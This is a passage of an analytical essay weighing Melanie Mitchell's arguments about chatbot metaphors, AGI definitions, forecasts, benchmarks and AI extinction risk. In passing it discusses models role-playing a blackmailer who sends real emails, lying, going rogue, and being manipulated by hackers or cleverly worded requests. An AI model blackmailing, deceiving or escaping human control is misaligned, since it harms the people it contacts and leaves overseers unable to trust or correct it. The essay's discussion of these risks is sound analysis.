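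Mitchell's legal example is copyright. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has defended training on copyrighted books by comparing it with a person who reads textbooks and creates new knowledge. Mitchell replies that he could not argue this if people thought of a chatbot as a library. In the TLS she writes that a mind does not infringe copyright by reading a book and thinking about it, whereas a library does if it hosts illegal copies. She is right that Nadella's argument depends on the metaphor, but courts need not accept either comparison. They can ask what was copied, for what purpose, and whether the result takes sales from the author.

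On regulation, Mitchell contrasts viewing AI as a tool, which governments might treat like a new medical device or car design, with viewing it as an agent that may "go rogue" and threaten our existence. Fear of rogue agents leads to more aggressive rules, such as limits on the computing power companies may use for training.

Someone could accept everything Mitchell says about role play and still want the aggressive rules. A model that is only playing a blackmailer still sends a real email if it has access to a real account, and its lack of any wish to do harm doesn't help the recipient. Role play may even be the more worrying explanation, because a system with a fixed goal is at least consistent, while one that takes its role from the text it is given might pick up a new role from any message it reads.

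Mitchell concedes much of this in her own recommendations, which are much the same as what a regulator who feared rogue minds would ask for. In the column on lying she warns that the move toward agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could lead to more misbehaviour outside the laboratory and leave systems open to hackers. She agrees with researchers who say that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, and wants AI systems to remain under human control. She expects this to conflict with most AI companies' commercial interests and with the American political climate, in which industrial competitiveness comes first.

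What people call a chatbot matters more when somebody has to take responsibility for what it says. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot had misled a customer about bereavement fares. According to the tribunal's decision, the airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, called the chatbot part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to compensate the customer.

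## Is artificial general intelligence near?

In public debates about future AI systems, Mitchell has argued that today's models lack humanlike understanding, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is far off, and that fears of AI wiping out humanity are overblown.

Mitchell's experiments bear directly only on the claim about understanding, and the other two claims do not follow from it. A machine could outperform people at most jobs without understanding the work as they do, and Mitchell and Krakauer allowed for such machines in 2023. Engineers could also build AGI from something other than a language model. Yann LeCun thinks language models have fundamental limits, but in 2023 he thought human-level AI might arrive by another route within five to 20 years. Even if AGI is decades away, it could be dangerous when it arrives, and that prospect would already be a problem today.

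### What would count as AGI

Mitchell's main point in her March 2024 *Science* column, "Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence", is that the field has no agreed definition of artificial general intelligence. Other researchers cite the column for this point. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, she explains that the term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who were frustrated that their field had narrowed to projects such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess program.

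The definitions now in use differ a good deal:

- Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, describes a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", according to Science Friday's *What Is AGI*, a radio interview with Mitchell.
- OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- François Chollet would accept a machine that learns new skills from as little information as a person needs.

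If a system needed a million examples to learn each new job but then did it better than any employee, it could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI but would fail Chollet's. The choice of definition also has financial consequences. Under an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, a panel of independent experts must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, so the panel will have to decide what counts as AGI.

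Mitchell thinks people disagree about AGI because they disagree about what intelligence is. She writes in The Yale Review that most of the AI field has treated bodies, inner drives and engagement with the world as irrelevant to intelligence. In her view, people learn because they are curious, keep intervening in the world and care about what happens to them. A researcher who thinks of intelligence as pure problem-solving will see much more progress towards AGI in each solved test than one who shares Mitchell's view.

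In 2024 Mitchell told Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing* that intelligence is a spectrum and that computers already do some intelligent things. She thought full human-level intelligence was "somewhat far away" because many aspects of it "are invisible to us". But if people cannot see what human intelligence consists of, they also cannot tell how much of it machines still lack, so her reason supports uncertainty about the timing more than it supports a long wait.

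### The Turing test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. Mitchell's August 2024 column, "The Turing test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence", is about what passing the test would mean. She told Communications of the ACM that people have taken the test too literally. She thinks Turing meant it as a way to think about machine intelligence, not as a well-defined test.

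Her best support comes from a 2023 experiment by researchers at the University of California San Diego. Judges took GPT-4 for a person in 41% of games, GPT-3.5 in 14%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 27%. Real people passed as human only 63% of the time. Nobody thinks ELIZA was more intelligent than GPT-3.5, so success in the game must depend on something else, probably in part on not sounding like a modern chatbot.

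Mitchell also said that language models had not passed the Turing test, but this claim was soon out of date. In March 2025, researchers at the same university reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual people. Her argument about what the test measures does not depend on whether a model passes it, but critics can reasonably ask whether she would have accepted any result.

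### Moving the goalposts

Critics complain that sceptics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, from November 2025, credits a version of this complaint to Douglas Hofstadter, Mitchell's doctoral adviser. He has argued that people redraw the border of "real intelligence" each time a machine crosses it, and dismiss the skill as mechanical so that humans stay special. For example, people treated chess as a mark of thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then gave it less weight.

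Mitchell's view of tests implies that it was sensible to give up chess as a test of general intelligence. People had assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play at Deep Blue's level, but Deep Blue could do nothing else. Some of the goals that machines have supposedly reached are also doubtful. For example, Scientific American's writer lists GPT-4's score in the top tenth on the bar exam, but that ranking depended on comparing it with unusually weak candidates.

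This answer is convincing only if the sceptic says in advance what would change her mind, and Mitchell's record on that is mixed. In 2023 her group wrote that good performance on many variations of a puzzle would be strong evidence that a system understood the concept. By 2025 the group also wanted the system to state the intended rule. That is a higher standard, though in December 2024, before her group published the results, Mitchell had already asked for studies of how well o3 could explain its reasoning.

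According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, four researchers argued in *Nature* early in 2026 that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Johnson, writing for the University of California, names them as the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. The four think people overlook this intelligence because of confusion about the term, unfair comparisons and the expectation that an intelligent machine will resemble a human.

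Chen and his co-authors worry that people will overlook intelligence that does not look human, while Mitchell worries that people will see intelligence in anything that sounds human. Experiments can guard against both mistakes. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how reliable a system has to be to count as general. No person can do everything, and individuals are often bad at things they should be good at. If "general" means handling a very wide range of problems at least as well as most people, Chen and his co-authors have a strong case, but Mitchell wants success on one problem to be a good sign of success on the next.

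### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell discusses whether artificial general intelligence is near in her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. The journal titled it "Jagged Intelligence", though she had suggested "The Nature of AI's Intelligence" (*On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"*, 2026). The phrase "jagged intelligence" was already in use for systems that excel at some problems and fail unexpectedly at similar ones. She mentions models that solve advanced mathematics but stumble on elementary-school problems, or that accurately summarise real books but also summarise books that do not exist.

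Jaggedness makes it hard to infer one ability from another. If a new employee writes a good contract, her manager can assume that she will read one competently, but he cannot assume the same of a model. Likewise, a forecaster cannot assume that a model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can do an accountant's work. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, who otherwise disagrees with her about understanding, as saying last autumn that the models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people".

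Mitchell objects to forecasts that AI will soon replace workers because they rely on benchmarks, which have the faults she has described elsewhere, and because they treat a job as a list of tasks. Workers also have to see how their tasks affect one another, adjust when something changes and deal with unforeseen problems. She quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less likely it is to resemble professional work.

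In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed nearly 2,800 AI researchers, whose forecasts differed greatly depending on whether they were asked about tasks or occupations. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The date for even odds that machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116. It is hard to see how machines could be better at every task for 69 years while some occupation remained beyond them. The respondents may have shared Mitchell's sense that a job is more than its tasks, or the wording may have led them to imagine different things. Both explanations are reasons to be wary of quoting either date as what experts expect.

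### Forecasts that failed, and one still open

Mitchell supports her objections with predictions that influential people have made:

| Who | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1985 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning better than radiologists | 2021 |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | Models "might" do everything software engineers do | July 2026 to January 2027 |
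| Sam Altman | AI replaces 40% of human jobs | 2030 |

Simon was plainly wrong. Hinton's forecast is harder to judge, because he both advised people to stop training radiologists and predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Mitchell replies that AI has replaced no radiologists in ten years and that there is a dire shortage of them.

The evidence on employment supports her. Steve Lohr reported in The New York Times in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. AI has clearly not emptied the profession, and acting on Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse. However, the number of radiologists does not show whether software reads scans better than they do. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not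 the direction. This illustrates Mitchell's distinction, because reading images is a large part of a radiologist's job, and software could become very good at it while hospitals went on hiring.

Her list includes only optimistic forecasts that failed, so it is not a fair sample. Sceptics have been wrong too. In 2018 she thought that larger networks and more data were unlikely to get AI past the barrier of meaning, and the improvement in language since then has surprised both optimists and sceptics. Her group's 2023 statements about how far machines were behind people on grid puzzles were out of date for the best systems in less than two years. These errors on both sides are a reason to distrust any forecast of when AGI will arrive, including "not soon".

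Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most testable prediction on the list. He said that the industry might be six to 12 months from models "doing all of what software engineers do end-to-end". Less than six months later, in June, Mitchell presented this as another doubtful prediction.

In "When AI builds itself" (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. But engineers also decide what to build, work out what customers need, and take responsibility when a change breaks something. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and the company has an interest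 in the result.

These figures make it unlikely that Amodei's forecast will come true in full by January 2027, since people were still leading most of the work in August at a company well placed to use its own product. But the figures also make it hard to put him in the same category as Simon. If the share of the work that Claude leads really did rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, he may turn out to be wrong by a year or two rather than by decades.

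The gap between a task and a finished product is easier to see outside the AI companies. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Something other than writing code was evidently holding back releases, as one would expect from Mitchell's argument about jobs.

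### Scores and profits in 2026

The best evidence against Mitchell's view that AGI is far off is how quickly models have progressed on longer and harder tasks. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

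The numbers have serious limits. METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and a correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks are mostly in software and have clear criteria for success, which real assignments often lack. A 50% success rate is also low. A model working unchecked on five such tasks in a row, each depending on the last, would finish all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

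Still, better test-taking does not easily explain the trend. A task that takes a skilled person two working days has many parts, and a model has to remember what it did earlier, notice what went wrong and change its plan. These are some of the abilities that Mitchell says are missing from tests of isolated tasks. But time horizons do not measure jaggedness, since a model could reach 16 hours on average while failing unpredictably at some tasks that take ten minutes.

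The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which Mitchell's essay mentions as an advanced test, is another example. "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level, was about 5% when that level appeared in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of the problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, declared the level saturated three months after Mitchell's essay came out.

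Few mathematicians could solve many of these problems, so the result reflects a remarkable ability. But a computer can check the answer to each problem, and companies find such problems the easiest to train models on. Kapoor and Narayanan's remark applies especially here. A saturated benchmark shows that forecasters who expected slow progress in mathematics were wrong, but it does not show how far the ability extends to work whose answers a computer can't check.

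The best evidence for Mitchell's side comes from businesses. McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Scores on several benchmarks rose from very low to nearly perfect in the same year, so they were a poor guide to profits.

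It is less clear whether the McKinsey figures are evidence about AGI. The figures are self-reported, and the 37% could have made larger gains even though their share stayed flat. Companies also take years to reorganise around a new technology, as people who regard AI as "normal technology" emphasise, so they would probably have been slow to profit even from a machine that everybody agreed was AGI. The figures support Mitchell's doubts about forecasts of sudden economic change much more than her doubts about what the machines can do.

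### The Munk Debate

In February 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Mitchell debated the computer scientist Stuart Russell on whether "the quest for true AI" was one of the great existential risks of the time (CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021)). She took the sceptical side then and again on 22 June 2023, this time on stage. She and LeCun spoke against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat", while Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it.

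Karl von Wendt, who writes about AI safety and thought Mitchell's side had the weaker case, compared the four in von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). By his account, their positions were:

| | Is superhuman AI foreseeable? | Is AI an existential threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Yes | Yes |
| Bengio | Yes, in five to 20 years | Yes |
| LeCun | Yes, though important elements are missing | No, people will keep it under control |
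| Mitchell | No | No, the fear has no scientific basis |

LeCun and Mitchell agreed about the risk of extinction but disagreed about whether AI would soon surpass people. Mitchell argued that AI would remain below human level for a long time and has no will of its own. She added that people have always feared new technology, that a superintelligent machine would be smart enough to understand what people wanted, and that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now.

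The argument about understanding what people want is the weakest of these. As one of von Wendt's readers pointed out, the worry is that a machine would understand human goals and not care about them. A con artist, for example, understands what his victim wants. The argument about distraction also assumes what it needs to prove, that the chance of extinction is too small to deserve public attention. Attention to a one-in-a-billion chance would be wasted, but most people would think a one-in-ten chance deserved it.

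Mitchell had a stronger case when she asked for evidence. Von Wendt's table originally gave 10% to 50% as Bengio's estimate of the risk. Bengio corrected him in a comment, saying the figure was the probability of superhuman AI. He had got it by asking researchers at a workshop to raise their hands.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI was an existential threat and 33% opposed it. Afterwards, 64% still supported it and 36% opposed it. The organisers declared Mitchell and LeCun the winners because opinion had moved three points in their direction (Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate*). The voting system had failed in the hall, so people voted later by email, and the number who did is unknown. Munk Debates (2023) later said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points is the net change, and more people may have changed their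 minds in both directions.

### Half of AI researchers

That spring Mitchell had checked a fast-spreading claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct from being unable to control AI. The figure came from a 2022 AI Impacts survey. Peter Denning recounts in Communications of the ACM that she found only 162 people had answered the question, so "half of AI researchers" was 81 people.

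Denning gives the number of respondents as 4,271, but that was roughly how many researchers AI Impacts had contacted. Of these, 738 took part, and the surveyors asked only some of them for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The popular version left out disempowerment, but a respondent who imagined people surviving under the control of machines could have answered 10% without expecting anyone to die.

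The same survey asked another group how likely AI advances were to lead to the same outcomes for any reason. Answers to this broader question should have been at least as high, because losing control is only one way AI could cause a disaster, but the median was 5%, compared with 10% for the narrower question. Grace (2022), who ran the survey, suggests that this may just be because different people answered the two questions and the typical answer was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The famous statistic therefore depended on which question people quoted.

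Mitchell was right that the survey could not support a statement about AI researchers in general. The small number of answers is the lesser problem, since the true share would probably lie between 42% and 58% if the 162 had been a random sample of the field. The greater problem is that 83% of the researchers invited never took part, and their views may differ. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher and a different person, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she had ignored her invitation. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to have their voices heard.

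AI Impacts has answered some of this criticism. In its much larger 2023 survey, it asked about extinction in four ways, and its *FAQ* reports a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The group also says that 95% of people who began the survey finished it, so few pessimists or optimists could have distorted the results by dropping out. The completion rate does not rule out bias from people who never began. But the 2023 results are too consistent to dismiss as 81 people's opinions, and Mitchell's criticism now applies to the statistic, not to the general finding that many researchers take the risk seriously.

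### Friedman, and the risks Mitchell worries about

In September 2025 the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman warned of approaching superintelligence and urged the United States and China to regulate AI together. He relied heavily on his friend Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. Mitchell responded on 15 September with a newsletter post, "Magical Thinking on AI". Friedman had written of AI teaching itself new languages and of chatbots with hidden agendas. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, Mitchell replied that training data can explain these examples, that others had debunked them, and that Friedman's large readership made such myths influential.

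Her explanation is a good reason not to treat a chatbot as a mysterious being, but a chatbot that is only playing a part can still cause damage. In practice her position is fairly close to Friedman's, since she also wants regulation, under human direction and based on facts.

By September 2026, researchers inside the companies were making claims at least as alarming as Friedman's. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Hinton has estimated the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk at up to 20%. Some people suspected that Hubinger's claims were advertising, because Anthropic was weeks from going public.

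These numbers have the weakness Mitchell identified in 2023. They are personal judgements, and there is no record of past extinctions by AI to check them against. It is harder than it was then to call them science fiction, because Hubinger and others work on these systems every day. But if no one can calculate the probability, calling it "negligible" is also a personal judgement. That was von Wendt's summary of Mitchell's estimate after she declined to give a number.

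The dangers she does take seriously mostly come from systems that fall well short of AGI. At the Munk Debate she spoke about misinformation and bias. In The Yale Review she worries about people trusting systems that cannot detect their own errors and that can be made to give out dangerous information with a cleverly worded request. She has also warned about hackers exploiting AI agents, and she wants society as a whole to decide what AI is for. These concerns do not depend on machines having minds or on when AGI might arrive.
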